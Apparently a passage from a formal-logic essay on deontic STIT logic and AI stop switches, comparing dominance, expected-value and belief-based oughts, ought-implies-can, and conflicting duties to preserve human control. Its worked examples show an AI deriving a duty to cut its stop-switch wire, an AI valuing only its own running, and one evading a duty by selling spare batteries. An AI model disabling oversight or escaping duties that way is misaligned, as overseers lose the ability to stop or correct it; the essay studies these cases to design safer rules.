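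Now suppose that the humans always specify the task well, which leaves only h₁, h₂ and h₅. Cutting the switch guarantees a value of 10, but if the AI keeps the switch, people might stop it even though it is useful. Cutting therefore dominates keeping, so ⊙[AI]L is true. Since L is false on h₁ and h₂, an AI that fulfils this duty also *deliberately* sees to the loss. It ought to disable the switch even if people would press it by mistake only once in a million times.

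In the full example, too, only the loss from mistaken presses prevents a duty to keep the wire. If stopping a well-specified AI caused no loss, perhaps because it could resume at once, h₁ would be worth 10 and keeping the wire would dominate. If a mistaken stop caused a loss of just 0.1, the duty would disappear again, because under dominance a large gain in one state can't offset even a small loss in another.

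One could protect the switch by subtracting a penalty p from the value of both histories in which the AI cuts the wire. Keeping dominates only if, in each state, cutting is no better than the *worst* result of keeping. With a good specification, this requires 10 − p ≤ 0, and with a bad one, any penalty is enough. A penalty of at least 10 therefore makes keeping the only undominated choice, so the AI ought to see to ¬L, whereas a penalty of 9 creates no such duty.

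The penalty has to be at least as large as the full loss from a mistaken stop, however rare such stops are, because the humans press later and only simultaneous choices count as states. Horty acknowledged that this is a simplification, since his account leaves chance events and other agents' later choices out of the states even though they are also outside the agent's control. Comparing state by state still allows a smaller penalty than comparing all the histories at once. That comparison would require a penalty of at least 20, because cutting after a good specification would have to be no better than keeping after a bad one.

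The problem with the bet also arises in this example if cutting the wire saves electricity worth 1. Then h₅, now worth 11, is the single best history, so it ought to *be* that the AI cuts the wire. Under the dominance ought, the AI still has no duty to cut it, because after a bad specification cutting gives −9, while keeping the wire might give 0.

### Whose values

Bartha's main objection to Horty's framework is that it gives each history a single value for everyone, which leaves no room for conflict between what is good for one agent and what is good overall. Even in the bet, the values of the outcomes depend on whose point of view one takes, because if the bookmaker's losses count as much as your winnings, all the outcomes are equally good. Bartha proposes letting the values differ between agents.

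Suppose an AI cares only about running, so it assigns 10 to every history on which it keeps running and 0 to every history on which it stops. Cutting the switch then gives 10 in both states, while keeping it gives 10 or 0 depending on the state. Cutting therefore dominates, and relative to its own values, the AI ought to disable the switch. A duty derived from values protects people only if someone has chosen the right values.

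### Adding probabilities

Dominance takes no account of how likely each outcome is. Let q be the probability of a good specification, and suppose that people press the switch with probability 0.1 after a good specification and 0.8 after a bad one. The expected values are:

- Keeping the wire: q(0.9 × 10) + (1 − q)(0.2 × −10) = 11q − 2
- Cutting the wire: q(10) + (1 − q)(−10) = 20q − 10

Cutting has the higher expected value when 9q > 8, that is, when the chance of a good specification exceeds 8/9.

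| Chance of a good specification | Keeping | Cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.45 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

Cutting the wire prevents both mistaken stops, which each lower utility by 10, and justified stops, which each raise it by 10. Cutting is therefore better when mistaken stops are more common than justified ones, which means 0.1q > 0.8(1 − q), or q > 8/9. If people pressed the switch twice as often after a good specification, the threshold would fall to 4/5. The AI therefore needs less confidence in the specification to favor cutting the wire when people are worse at using the switch.

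Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an ought of this kind. They replace the undominated choices with the choices of highest expected value, assuming that the agent will also choose as well as possible later. The agent ought to see to whatever all of these choices guarantee. In the example, the AI ought to see to L when q is above 8/9 and to ¬L when q is below 8/9. At exactly 8/9, it has neither duty.

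A much smaller penalty is now enough to protect the switch. Before the penalty, cutting the wire beats keeping it by 9q − 8, which is at most 1, so with any penalty above 1 the AI has a duty to keep the wire whatever the value of q. The dominance ought required a penalty of 10 because it depends on whether a mistaken press is possible, not on its probability, which is only one in ten.

An ought about the present choice alone can also fail to cover what the AI might do later. Suppose the AI could cut the wire today or tomorrow. Leaving it intact today does not guarantee that the AI won't cut it tomorrow, so an ought about today's choice alone cannot require that the wire stay intact on both days. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a *strategic* ought, adapted from Horty, which concerns what the agent's best plan guarantees if the agent follows it to the end. A strategic ought can require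 a plan that leaves the wire intact on both days.

All of these results depend on knowing the probability of each outcome. If only q is known, one might require a choice to have the higher expected value however people use the switch. Neither choice passes this test for any q strictly between 0 and 1, because cutting is better if people press after every good specification and never after a bad one, and keeping is better if they do the reverse. Choosing the option with the better worst case doesn't decide between them either, because both can end at −10.

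### What the AI knows and what it believes

In practice, people usually specify a task before the AI acts, so the specification is already fixed when the AI acts. By the dominance ought, the AI ought to cut the wire if the specification is good and keep it if the specification is bad. But the AI may be unable to tell whether the specification is good, in which case it does not know which duty it has.

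Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss similar puzzles by Horty. In one, somebody hides a coin on a table, and an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. A correct bet pays €10, a wrong one pays nothing, and declining pays €5. Whichever side is up, betting on that side is the best choice, so the agent knows that it ought to bet, even though it might end up with €5 less than if it had declined.

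They call Horty's original ought *objective* and add a *subjective* one. For the subjective ought, a choice must be better than the alternatives in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Subjectively, the agent has no duty to bet, and the AI has no duty to cut the wire or to keep it. This matches the original example, in which the humans specify the task while the AI is choosing.

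In another of the puzzles, declining also pays €10. Intuitively, the agent ought to decline, since this guarantees the best result. But by the objective ought, the agent doesn't know that it ought to decline, because a correct bet is just as good. By the subjective ought, it ought to decline, as intuition suggests. A stop switch has the same structure when a mistaken stop loses nothing. If the specification is good, the AI's two choices are equally good, so it has no objective duty to keep the wire. Subjectively, it ought to keep the wire, because doing so is never worse and might be better.

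Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add a third ought based on what the agent believes. For each choice, they multiply the value of each history by the probability the agent assigns to it, given its information, and add up the results. The agent ought to see to whatever the choices with the highest totals guarantee. In their example, an anaesthetist reads on a chart that a patient has not eaten. The chart is wrong, and the anaesthetic kills the patient. Successful preparation for surgery is worth 1, withholding the anaesthetic is worth 0, and the patient's death is worth −1. The anaesthetist considers an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one. Objectively she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, subjectively she has no duty either way, and given her beliefs she ought to administer it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take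 this as a good reason to excuse her.

The same reasoning would excuse an AI that disables its switch. Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.95 to its specification being good, above the threshold of 8/9, but the specification is bad. Objectively the AI ought to keep the wire, but given its beliefs it ought to cut it. Such an excuse is a poor basis for a safety rule, though it may be appropriate when judging a doctor who did her best. People want a stop switch largely for cases in which an AI is confident and wrong, and in those cases the belief-based ought requires the AI to remove the switch.

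### The dominance ought applied to self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. They translated four of the rules into formulas and considered the other two too vague. Translating "Do not hit someone from behind" already required a choice. With φ for such a collision, they considered two versions:

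- ⊙[car]¬φ: the car ought to guarantee that it hits nobody from behind.
- ⊙[car]¬[car]ᵈφ: the car ought not to deliberately see to it that it does.

The car's obligations to guarantee safety and not to rule it out have the same structure as the duties to preserve an ability and not to remove it. If a collision has become unavoidable, the car no longer has the first obligation and trivially satisfies the second. Over a long stretch of road, there may be no action that guarantees safety, and the car then keeps violating the first obligation through no fault of its own. The second is more permissive because the car can comply by leaving a safe outcome open.

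Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also derived a consequence of the proposal that they consider undesirable. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and other cars. But a car that brakes repeatedly can cause the driver behind it to brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. They interpret the proposal as allowing the car to refrain from refraining from such an accident, which is equivalent to seeing to it. The derivation is valid, but it covers fewer cases than they suggest, because seeing to an accident means guaranteeing it. A car that brakes erratically usually leaves the other drivers some chance to avoid the crash, so it contributes to the outcome without guaranteeing it, as an AI does when it skips maintenance.

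To find out which obligations a particular controller has, they wrote a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a model. The model assigns a numerical weight to each transition, and the program calculates the best and worst total value that could follow each action. It discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst value, then tests whether all the remaining actions guarantee the required result. This shows whether the car has an obligation, but not whether it fulfils it. If the model represents other drivers only as uncertainty about what happens next, the program can miss duties, because it compares whole ranges of values instead of comparing actions state by state.

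The program was run on a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. The car was not obliged to guarantee that it would never collide, except in a state where it had safely abandoned the manoeuvre, because in every other state a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did. The model was then changed so that a collision required both that the car refuse to yield and that another driver be aggressive. With a heavy weight on yielding, yielding was the only optimal action as the car passed an entry, and the car was obliged to avoid a collision at the next step. With different weights, refusing to yield was also optimal, so the obligation disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively.

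In another test, an ambulance had permission to leave the motorway early under the original model, but lost it when the weights favoured courteous cruising. These results come from one small model with weights chosen for illustration, so we can learn little from them about real cars. But they are good evidence that a change of weights can easily create or remove a duty, even when nobody intended to change the rules.

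### Duties derived from values and duties imposed by rule

The general ought ⊗ can give the same answers as the dominance ought. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) reports an earlier result that one can transform Horty's utilitarian models into equivalent models without utilities. For instance, if cutting the wire carries a penalty of 10, one can leave out the numbers and count exactly h₁ to h₄ as ideal. The two approaches give different answers when the stakes change.

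Suppose that the task is worth 1,000 instead of 10, that a bad specification would do 1,000 worth of harm, and that the penalty for cutting the wire is still 10. If the chance of a good specification is 0.99, keeping the wire has an expected value of 889, while cutting it has an expected value of 980 before the penalty and 970 after it. The expected-value ought therefore requires the AI to disable the switch. The dominance ought gives no duty either way, because keeping the wire would dominate only if the penalty were at least 1,000. The duty not to remove, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL, does not depend on what the task is worth, and it still holds as long as the AI does not deliberately see to the loss in any ideal situation.

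The obvious response is to set an enormous penalty, which requires someone to decide what the penalty is for. We can return to the switch whose battery either the AI or a contractor can replace. We ignore the value of the task, subtract 1 for maintenance, and subtract 100 when the penalty applies. In each cell, the first number is the value if the penalty applies whenever L is true, and the second is the value if it applies only when the AI deliberately sees to L.

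| | Contractor services the switch | Contractor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI maintains the switch** | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 |
| **AI skips maintenance** | 0 / 0 | −100 / 0 |
| **AI cuts the wire** | −100 / −100 | −100 / −100 |

If the penalty applies to the loss of the ability itself, maintaining the switch and skipping maintenance are both undominated, so the AI ought not to remove the ability but has no duty to preserve it. If maintenance used no resources, the AI would also have a duty to preserve the ability. If the penalty applies only to deliberate removal, skipping maintenance dominates maintaining the switch, so the AI ought to skip maintenance, even if the designer meant only to forbid sabotage. With ⊗, a designer also has to choose between a duty not to remove the ability and a duty to preserve it, but the formula makes the choice explicit.

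Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, similarly argues that building ethical rules into a utility function is easy but gives designers no clear way to reason about how the rules interact. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prefer explicit obligations for this reason. In one of their examples, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital, earning 10 points for arriving and losing 1 for every other space it occupies. The shortest route earns the most, but the designers also want to keep the drone away from a children's playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the drone an explicit obligation to avoid the playground with a high probability instead of adjusting the rewards, which they think becomes more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply.

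The obligation is probabilistic because the drone sometimes slips in a direction it did not choose, so a strict prohibition might be impossible to satisfy. A similar rule for a stop switch could require an AI to keep the probability of L below one in a million. That rule would cover an AI that makes the loss very likely without guaranteeing it, a case that [AI]ᵈL does not cover.

The best argument for deriving duties from values is that an absolute rule ignores the harm that following it can cause. Suppose the wire to the stop switch has short-circuited and will set a hospital on fire unless the AI cuts it, and an engineer can replace the wire an hour later. The duty not to remove human abilities forbids cutting it. If duties are derived from values, the harm from the fire can outweigh the penalty for disabling the switch. People could add an exception for emergencies to the rule, but then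 the AI would have to judge whether there is an emergency, and it could be confidently wrong about that as well.

Values can also determine what an agent ought to do after it has violated a duty. Shea-Blymyer discusses a rule that a cottage must have no fence, but that if it has one, the fence must be white. If no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and any other fence 7, the owner ought to have no fence. If we compare only the histories with a fence, the owner ought to have a white one. Similarly, keeping a stop switch's wire could be worth 9, cutting it where people can easily repair it 8, and cutting it where they cannot reach it 7. The AI then ought to keep the wire. If it does cut the wire, it ought to do so where people can repair it, although the duty not to remove implies nothing about where to cut.

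This advantage does not reliably extend to later repairs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that an agent with a duty to do something eventually may put it off and no longer have that duty at the next moment, even though it could still do it. This can happen because, once the agent has made a worse choice than it should have, a different course of action may be best. An AI that ought to repair a switch could therefore lose that duty by delaying.

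For stop switches, the case for a rule seems stronger. An AI that calculates its duty from values may disable the switch because its values are wrong or because it is too confident, and these are two of the main reasons people would want to stop it. Under such a rule, people must accept some losses, including some in emergencies that nobody foresaw.

An AI can follow a rule and still pursue its other goals. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a method for improving an agent's behaviour at its task while it satisfies an obligation. They point out that STIT duties of this kind derive from maximising value, so the agent in effect maximises two value functions, one of them implicit. An AI that used this method to obey the duty not to remove would do its task as well as it could without disabling the switch. One can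 then calculate how much expected value the AI loses by following the rule. In the wire example with a 0.95 chance of a good specification, keeping the wire lowers expected value by 0.55, or by 55 if the stakes are 1,000 instead of 10.

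## When the obligation can be met and when it is empty

The expected value that an AI loses by following a rule matters only if the AI can follow it. Philosophers call the general principle "ought implies can" and usually credit it to Kant, although Aristotle relied on it and Roman lawyers had an equivalent maxim. Van Berkel and Lyon collected ten versions of the principle and worked out what each assumes about the operator ⊗. Their framework can show when an AI is able to fulfil its duty not to disable the stop switch, and when it cannot violate that duty.

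### Which situations are ideal

The models consist of *situations*, which correspond to the pairs m/h of a moment and a history. As before, ⊗φ is true at m/h if φ is true in every situation that is ideal for the agent from the standpoint of m/h. The ideal situations must be the same for every history through a moment, so it is always settled what an agent ought to do. Four further conditions are optional:

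- D2: at least one situation is ideal.
- D3: every ideal situation lies within the present moment.
- D4: if a situation is ideal, so is every other situation in the same choice of the agent.
- D5: at least one choice of the agent consists entirely of ideal situations.

If D2 fails at a moment, no situation is ideal there, so "φ is true in every ideal situation" holds for any φ. The AI then ought to cut the wire and ought to keep it. If D3 fails, every ideal situation may be out of reach. For an AI whose stop switch has a dying battery, the only ideal situation might be one in which somebody replaced the battery yesterday.

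The contractor who may service the switch illustrates D4. Suppose the only ideal situation is the one where the AI skips maintenance and the contractor comes, because that is the cheapest way to keep the switch working. The humans keep their ability, so ⊗¬L is true. But skipping maintenance doesn't guarantee that they keep it, so ⊗[AI]¬L is false. D4 rules out such a model. If skipping maintenance is ideal when the contractor comes, it must also be ideal when the contractor stays away, and then ⊗¬L is false too. Under D4, what ought to be the case for an agent and what the agent ought to see to are always the same. D2, D3 and D4 together give ⊗ the logic of Horty's dominance ought.

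D4 does not affect the duty not to remove, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL, because [AI]ᵈL has the same truth value throughout each of the AI's choices.

### Ten versions of "ought implies can"

The table shows what each version requires of an obligation ⊗φ and which optional conditions are enough to make that version a law of the logic.

| Version | ⊗φ requires | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬⊗¬φ | D2 |
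| Actual possibility | ◇φ | D2, D3 |
| Ability | ◇[i]φ | D3, D5 |
| Violability* | ◇¬φ | none |
| Refrainability* | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | none |
| Opportunity* | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | D2, D3 |
| Ability and opportunity* | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ | D3, D5 |
| Control* | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | D3, D5 |
| Normative possibility | ⊗◇φ | none |
| Normative ability | ⊗◇[i]φ | D4 |

The versions differ in which obligations they rule out. An eclipse of the moon is possible, so the first two versions allow an obligation to bring one about. The ability version doesn't, because nobody has a choice that guarantees an eclipse. According to van Berkel and Lyon, Michael Stocker arguably held the control version, while Georg Henrik von Wright and Peter Vranas seem to favour something like ability and opportunity. E. J. Lemmon rejected even the requirement that obligations be logically possible to meet, because he thought that real moral dilemmas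 exist. Jaakko Hintikka preferred a weaker principle, on which it only *ought* to be the case that people can do what they ought to do.

The versions marked with an asterisk do not hold for ⊗ itself. It is true in every ideal situation that two and two make four, so ⊗ makes this obligatory, and nobody can violate it. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore define two narrower oughts:

- ⊗ᵈφ means ⊗φ ∧ ◇¬φ: φ is obligatory and might turn out false.
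- ⊗ᶜφ means ⊗φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ: φ is obligatory and the agent could guarantee that it is false.

The control version uses ⊗ᶜ and the other four use ⊗ᵈ. Van Berkel and Lyon concede that this may look ad hoc. Violability, for instance, is now true by definition, so it no longer limits what can be obligatory. It still separates obligations that somebody could violate from those nobody could.

The formulas for refrainability and violability are equivalent, although Van Berkel and Lyon introduce refrainability as the stronger condition. They do so because a gust of wind might close a window that an agent ought to keep open, which would be a violation the agent did not cause. If φ is false on some history, the agent's choice on that history does not guarantee φ, so [i]¬[i]φ is true there. Conversely, if some choice does not guarantee φ, then φ is false on some history in that choice.

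### Why the duty not to remove can always be met

At any moment, the AI has a choice that fulfils the duty not to remove:

1. If [AI]ᵈL is false on every history through the moment, every choice fulfils the duty.
2. Otherwise, [AI]ᵈL is true on some history. By the definition of the deliberative operator, L is then false on some other history through the same moment. Call it h″.
3. The AI's choice on h″ contains h″ itself, so it does not guarantee L. [AI]ᵈL is therefore false on h″.
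4. [AI]ᵈL has the same truth value throughout a choice, so the AI's choice on h″ guarantees ¬[AI]ᵈL.

Hence ◇[AI]¬[AI]ᵈL is true at every moment in every model. An AI deliberately sees to the loss only if another choice would have left the loss avoidable, and that other choice fulfils the duty. The proof doesn't use the conditions on ideal situations or any fact about L. It also covers the narrower definitions of removal that use the present or the default baseline. An AI can therefore always fulfil this duty, whatever it or anyone else has done before.

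Whether the AI can *violate* the duty is a separate question. Let φ be the content of the duty, ¬[AI]ᵈL. Three of the ten versions then reduce to the same condition:

- Violability requires ◇¬φ, which is ◇[AI]ᵈL.
- Refrainability requires ◇[AI]¬[AI]φ, which is equivalent to violability and therefore to ◇[AI]ᵈL.
- Control requires ◇[AI]φ ∧ ◇[AI]¬φ. The first half is always true, as the proof above shows. The second half is ◇[AI][AI]ᵈL, which is equivalent to ◇[AI]ᵈL because [AI]ᵈL does not vary within a choice.

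All three versions therefore require that the AI has the ability to take the human's ability away, the opportunity to do so, and the two combined. So philosophers' disagreement about what "can" means makes no difference here. In the wire example, the AI can cut the wire at m₀, so the duty meets all these requirements. If an engineer has run the wire through a steel pipe that the AI can't open, the duty meets none of them.

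The same condition is the whole difference between the duty not to remove and the duty to refrain. Given D2 and D3,

⊗[AI]ᵈ¬[AI]ᵈL ↔ (⊗¬[AI]ᵈL ∧ ◇[AI]ᵈL).

Both directions follow from earlier results. The duty to refrain implies the duty not to remove. Given D2 and D3, it also implies that the AI can take the ability away. Conversely, if the AI can take the ability away, the two duties are equivalent by D3.

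The right-hand side of the equivalence is also the definition of ⊗ᵈ¬[AI]ᵈL. Since control and violability coincide for this duty, ⊗ᶜ¬[AI]ᵈL is also equivalent to the right-hand side. The duty to refrain is therefore the duty not to remove, restricted to moments at which the AI could violate it.

### When the duty to preserve is impossible to meet

The duty to preserve, ⊗[AI]¬L, behaves differently. The AI can meet it if ◇[AI]¬L is true, that is, if some choice guarantees that the humans will be able to stop it. The AI can fall short of it if some choice does not guarantee this, which is the case exactly when ◇L is true. These two conditions are independent enough to produce three different combinations:

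| Situation | Preserve: can be met | Preserve: can be violated | Not to remove: can be met | Not to remove: can be violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can maintain the switch, skip maintenance or cut the wire | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The wire runs through a steel pipe | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A vandal might smash the switch at the same moment | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing can disable the switch by the next moment | yes | no | yes | no |
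| The wire is already cut for good | no | yes | yes | no |

In the last row, the duty to preserve meets the violability requirement only because the AI cannot avoid violating it. Van Berkel and Lyon make the same point about a duty to create an eclipse, which is very easy to violate.

Whether the AI still has the duty when it cannot meet it depends on D2 and D3. If both hold, ⊗[AI]¬L requires an ideal situation within the present moment in which the AI guarantees ¬L. If a vandal is possible, no such situation exists, so the AI has no duty to preserve the ability. If D3 does not hold, the ideal situation might be one without vandals. In that case, the AI has the duty and violates it whatever it does.

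Both results have drawbacks. It seems unfair to count the mere possibility of a vandal as a failure by the AI, and a monitor that always reports a violation soon becomes useless. But if the duty lapses whenever the AI cannot meet it, the AI can escape the duty by making itself unable to meet it. Suppose the AI sells its last spare battery today, while the switch still works. Tomorrow, when the old battery is about to die, no choice the AI has will guarantee ¬L, so it will have no duty to preserve the ability. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the sale as well as the maintenance.

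For this duty, the control version also gives different results for equivalent formulas. Given D4, ⊗[AI]¬L and ⊗¬L are equivalent. With the steel pipe in place, the first satisfies control because the AI can maintain the switch, which guarantees ¬L, or skip maintenance, which does not. The second would satisfy control only if the AI also had a choice that guarantees L, and it has none. The difference arises from the meaning of Stocker's phrase "able not to do it". Van Berkel and Lyon point out that the phrase also has a weaker reading, on which control amounts only to ability and opportunity. On that reading, both formulas satisfy control.

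### Whether an empty duty is a defect

The duty not to remove is *empty* at a moment if the AI has no way of violating it. Von Wright treated "no vacuous obligations" as a central principle of deontic logic. A duty that nobody could violate does not guide anyone, and fulfilling it seems to earn no credit. Under a related principle, agents are culpable only if they could have done otherwise.

But people who design AI systems often want the duty to be empty. The engineer installs the steel pipe to make obedience unnecessary, so it would be strange to object that the pipe makes the duty empty.

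Allowing empty duties also lets designers require ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL at every moment without knowing when the AI will have access to the wire, because the AI can always comply. But given D2 and D3, a rule that imposes the duty to refrain at every moment becomes inconsistent as soon as somebody installs the pipe.

Empty duties are a problem mainly because we can learn nothing from them about the AI or its rules. If the AI cannot take the ability away, ¬[AI]ᵈL is settled, so by D3 it is true in every ideal situation. The obligation then holds for any AI, including one whose designers never thought about stop switches and one that would cut the wire at the first opportunity. Suppose an AI fulfilled the duty at 10,000 logged moments but could have reached the wire at only three of them. Only those three moments are evidence of how it behaves when it has the opportunity.

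An empty duty doesn't necessarily mean that the humans are safe. The duty is empty when ◇[AI]ᵈL is false, which can happen in two ways. If no choice of the AI guarantees L, as with the steel pipe, the humans may be safe from interference. If L is already settled, as it is once the wire has been cut for good, they have already lost the ability. □L is true only in the second case, so a safety report should give the truth values of both ◇[AI]ᵈL and □L along with the AI's record of compliance.

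I would therefore not build violability into the rule itself.

### When two duties conflict

Although an AI can always meet a single duty not to remove an ability, it may be unable to meet two of them at once. Suppose a power failure leaves one working power line. The AI can connect it to the stop switch or to a channel through which people can correct the AI's goals without its cooperation. It can also leave both without power. Nobody else can restore the power before the next moment. Let c again mean that the AI's goals are as the humans specify, and let

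N = X¬◇[H]Xc,

which means that at the next moment the humans will have no choice that guarantees that the AI's goals are corrected.

| AI's option | L | N | Duties it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers the stop switch | false | true | not to remove the ability to correct |
| Powers the correction channel | true | false | not to remove the ability to stop |
| Powers neither | true | true | both |

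With a second power line, the humans could have both of these abilities, whereas two operators cannot have opposed abilities at the same moment.

Given D2 and D3, the AI cannot have both duties:

1. Suppose that ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL and ⊗¬[AI]ᵈN are both true. Then ¬[AI]ᵈL and ¬[AI]ᵈN are both true in every ideal situation.
2. By D2, there is at least one ideal situation, and by D3 it lies within the present moment.
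3. The table shows that on every history through the present moment, the AI deliberately sees to L or to N. This contradicts step 1.

Lyon and van Berkel use a more everyday example in their 2024 paper. Yara has promised to return a hammer to Kai before noon and to collect a parcel for Lisa from a post office that closes at noon. She can keep either promise but not both. Each obligation passes the ability test on its own, but ⊗ combines them into an obligation to do both, which fails the test. Treating both promises as obligations therefore leads to a contradiction.

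A designer can use the contradiction as a warning that a set of rules does not cover every circumstance. The designer can respond in at least three ways.

#### Ranking the duties

People could decide in advance that the stop switch takes priority over the correction channel. The only ideal situations are then those in which the AI powers the switch. ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL is true, and the duty to leave the channel open is suspended until the AI can fulfil both. But the AI can keep the switch powered only by closing the channel, so ⊗[AI]ᵈN is also true. The ranking therefore obliges the AI to take away people's ability to correct it, rather than merely excusing it for doing so.

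That is acceptable if the conflict is genuine. However, the AI might have caused it, for example by using up the reserve power on its own computations one moment earlier. Both safeguards still worked at the next moment, so this violated neither duty. A further duty could close the gap:

⊗¬[AI]ᵈX□([AI]ᵈL ∨ [AI]ᵈN).

The AI ought not to see to it that at the next moment it will have to take away one ability or the other. The AI can always meet this duty too, if we consider the duty alone, because the proof that a duty not to remove can always be met does not depend on what L means.

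#### Requiring the AI to leave one ability

A weaker rule would require the AI to leave at least one of the abilities in place. The formula ⊗(¬[AI]ᵈL ∨ ¬[AI]ᵈN) expresses this rule in the power failure, where it forbids only powering neither, but it fails when only one ability is left. Suppose the stop switch is already permanently broken. L is then settled, so the AI does not deliberately see to L, whatever it does. The AI therefore fulfils the duty even if it also closes the correction channel.

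The formula ⊗¬[AI]ᵈ(L ∧ N) avoids this. If the switch is dead, closing the channel guarantees that the humans have neither ability, and leaving it open might have prevented that, so closing it is a violation. The formula ⊗¬[AI]ᵈ(L ∨ N) is much worse. In the power failure, the humans will lose one ability or the other whatever the AI does, so L ∨ N is settled and the formula permits the AI to leave both safeguards without power.

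Requiring the AI to leave people just one ability is too weak as a permanent rule, because the AI could disable the stop switch even when there was no conflict, as long as the correction channel worked. The requirement makes more sense as a fallback for when there is a conflict. Even then, the AI would choose which kind of control people keep, and people may want to make that choice themselves.

#### Tolerating the dilemma

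Lemmon's view suggests keeping both duties and accepting that the AI will violate one. Giving up D2 would be a mistake, since a moment without ideal situations makes everything obligatory. Giving up D3 works better, because the ideal situations can then be ones in which both lines have power, and both duties are true although the AI cannot meet them together. Alternatively, each rule can have its own ought operator, with its own ideal situations. Both operators can satisfy D2 and D3 because no situation has to be ideal according to both rules.

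The advantage is that the violation remains visible, so an AI with a duty to repair whatever it has taken away still has to restore the ability it sacrificed. The disadvantage is that the duties no longer guide the AI's choice. Powering neither safeguard violates both duties and is plainly the worst option, but ⊗ only separates ideal situations from all others, so it can't rank this option below the other non-ideal ones.

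| AI's option | Ranking, with the switch first | Leaving at least one | Tolerating the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers the stop switch | permitted | permitted | violates one duty |
| Powers the correction channel | forbidden | permitted | violates one duty |
| Powers neither | forbidden | forbidden | violates both duties |

A designer could use both ranking and two separate oughts. Ranking seems best for an AI that has to act, since it gives a definite answer that people have chosen beforehand. Two separate oughts are better for reviewing what happened, because they show which ability somebody still has to restore.

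### What a computer can check

Checking such arguments by hand becomes unreliable as rules accumulate. In *Automating Agential Reasoning*, Lyon and van Berkel (2019) gave a search procedure for STIT without oughts that always terminates if there is only one agent. Their 2024 procedure covers several agents and adds ⊗, with conditions D2, D3 and D4 built in. It determines whether any formula made from □, [i], ⊗ and the usual connectives is true in every model. If the formula is, the procedure produces a proof; if not, it produces a finite model in which the formula is false. Unlike Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker, it needs no model as input.

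The procedure starts from the assumption that the formula is false somewhere and derives the consequences, adding new situations as needed. For ◇¬[AI]ᵈp, for example, the starting assumption is that [AI]ᵈp is true in every situation. Then p is true in every situation, because the AI's choices guarantee it, but p is also false in at least one, because the operator is deliberative. This is a contradiction, so the formula is valid. If instead nothing more follows and no contradiction has appeared, the situations generated so far form a counter-model.

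Lyon and van Berkel show that without a safeguard the search can run forever, even on ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q with two agents who have at most two choices each, because every new situation requires another. They therefore stop expanding a situation if an earlier one on the same branch carries exactly the same information. The search then always ends, which proves that the logic is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure answers every question of this kind in finite time. Murakami had already established decidability for the dominance ought in 2004, by a different method that did not produce proofs.

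A finite time can still be long. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result by Balbiani and colleagues that, for STIT without oughts, the problem is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with several. In the worst case, the time needed with several agents grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. The formulas in this section are short, but a full rulebook for an AI would be long.

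Lyon and van Berkel describe three uses of the procedure, and each has a counterpart for the stop switch.

*Duty checking* determines whether an obligation follows from given rules and facts. Suppose Yara ought to reach Kai by noon, and walking would get her there in time. It doesn't follow that she ought to walk, and the program finds a counter-model in which she arrives some other way. If walking is the only way to arrive in time, the duty to walk follows. Similarly, if installing a software update would always amount to deliberately disabling the stop switch, the duty not to remove implies that the AI ought not to install it. This doesn't follow if the update only *might* disable the switch.

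*Compliance checking* determines whether a planned choice is compatible with the rules by testing whether the rules imply an obligation to do the opposite. Testing only whether the choice and the rules are logically consistent would miss violations, because there is no contradiction in saying that a cyclist ought to ride on the left but rides on the right. The risky update passes the compliance check because the duty not to remove abilities forbids only choices that guarantee the loss.

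*Joint fulfilment checking* determines whether an agent can meet all its obligations in given circumstances. It would detect the conflict between the stop switch and the correction channel, as it does with Yara's two promises. It would not work for the version that gives up D3, because the 2024 procedure assumes D3. The 2020 paper has proof rules for all sixteen combinations of D2 to D5, but leaves for later work a search procedure that always terminates.

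All these checks treat L and N as simple letters, p and q. The proofs of the results above do not depend on what L and N mean, so they remain valid when L and N replace p and q. But the program cannot analyse L itself, because its models represent a single moment and L is about the choices that the humans will have at the next one. Analysing L would require models with several moments and rules for X. Lyon and van Berkel describe decidability as an open question for various temporal extensions of deontic STIT. L refers to nothing more than two moments ahead, so a search of limited depth might be enough, though somebody would have to prove that such a search always ends with the right answer.

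The 2024 procedure also has no modalities for groups. For the basic duty, one can treat all humans as one agent, since H appears in L only as a whole and its choices are independent of the AI's. This fails for rules about both humanity and a smaller group, such as the operators on duty. If the operators can stop the AI, so can humanity, and a duty to preserve the operators' ability implies a duty to preserve humanity's. If p stands for humanity's loss of this ability and q for the operators' loss of it, the program would report that the implication is invalid and return a counter-model in which the operators can stop the AI but humanity cannot. Adding the premise □(p → q) fixes this case. With many overlapping groups, someone would have to add every such premise by hand, and a missing one would produce wrong answers.

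## Ways humans lose control without the AI seeing to it

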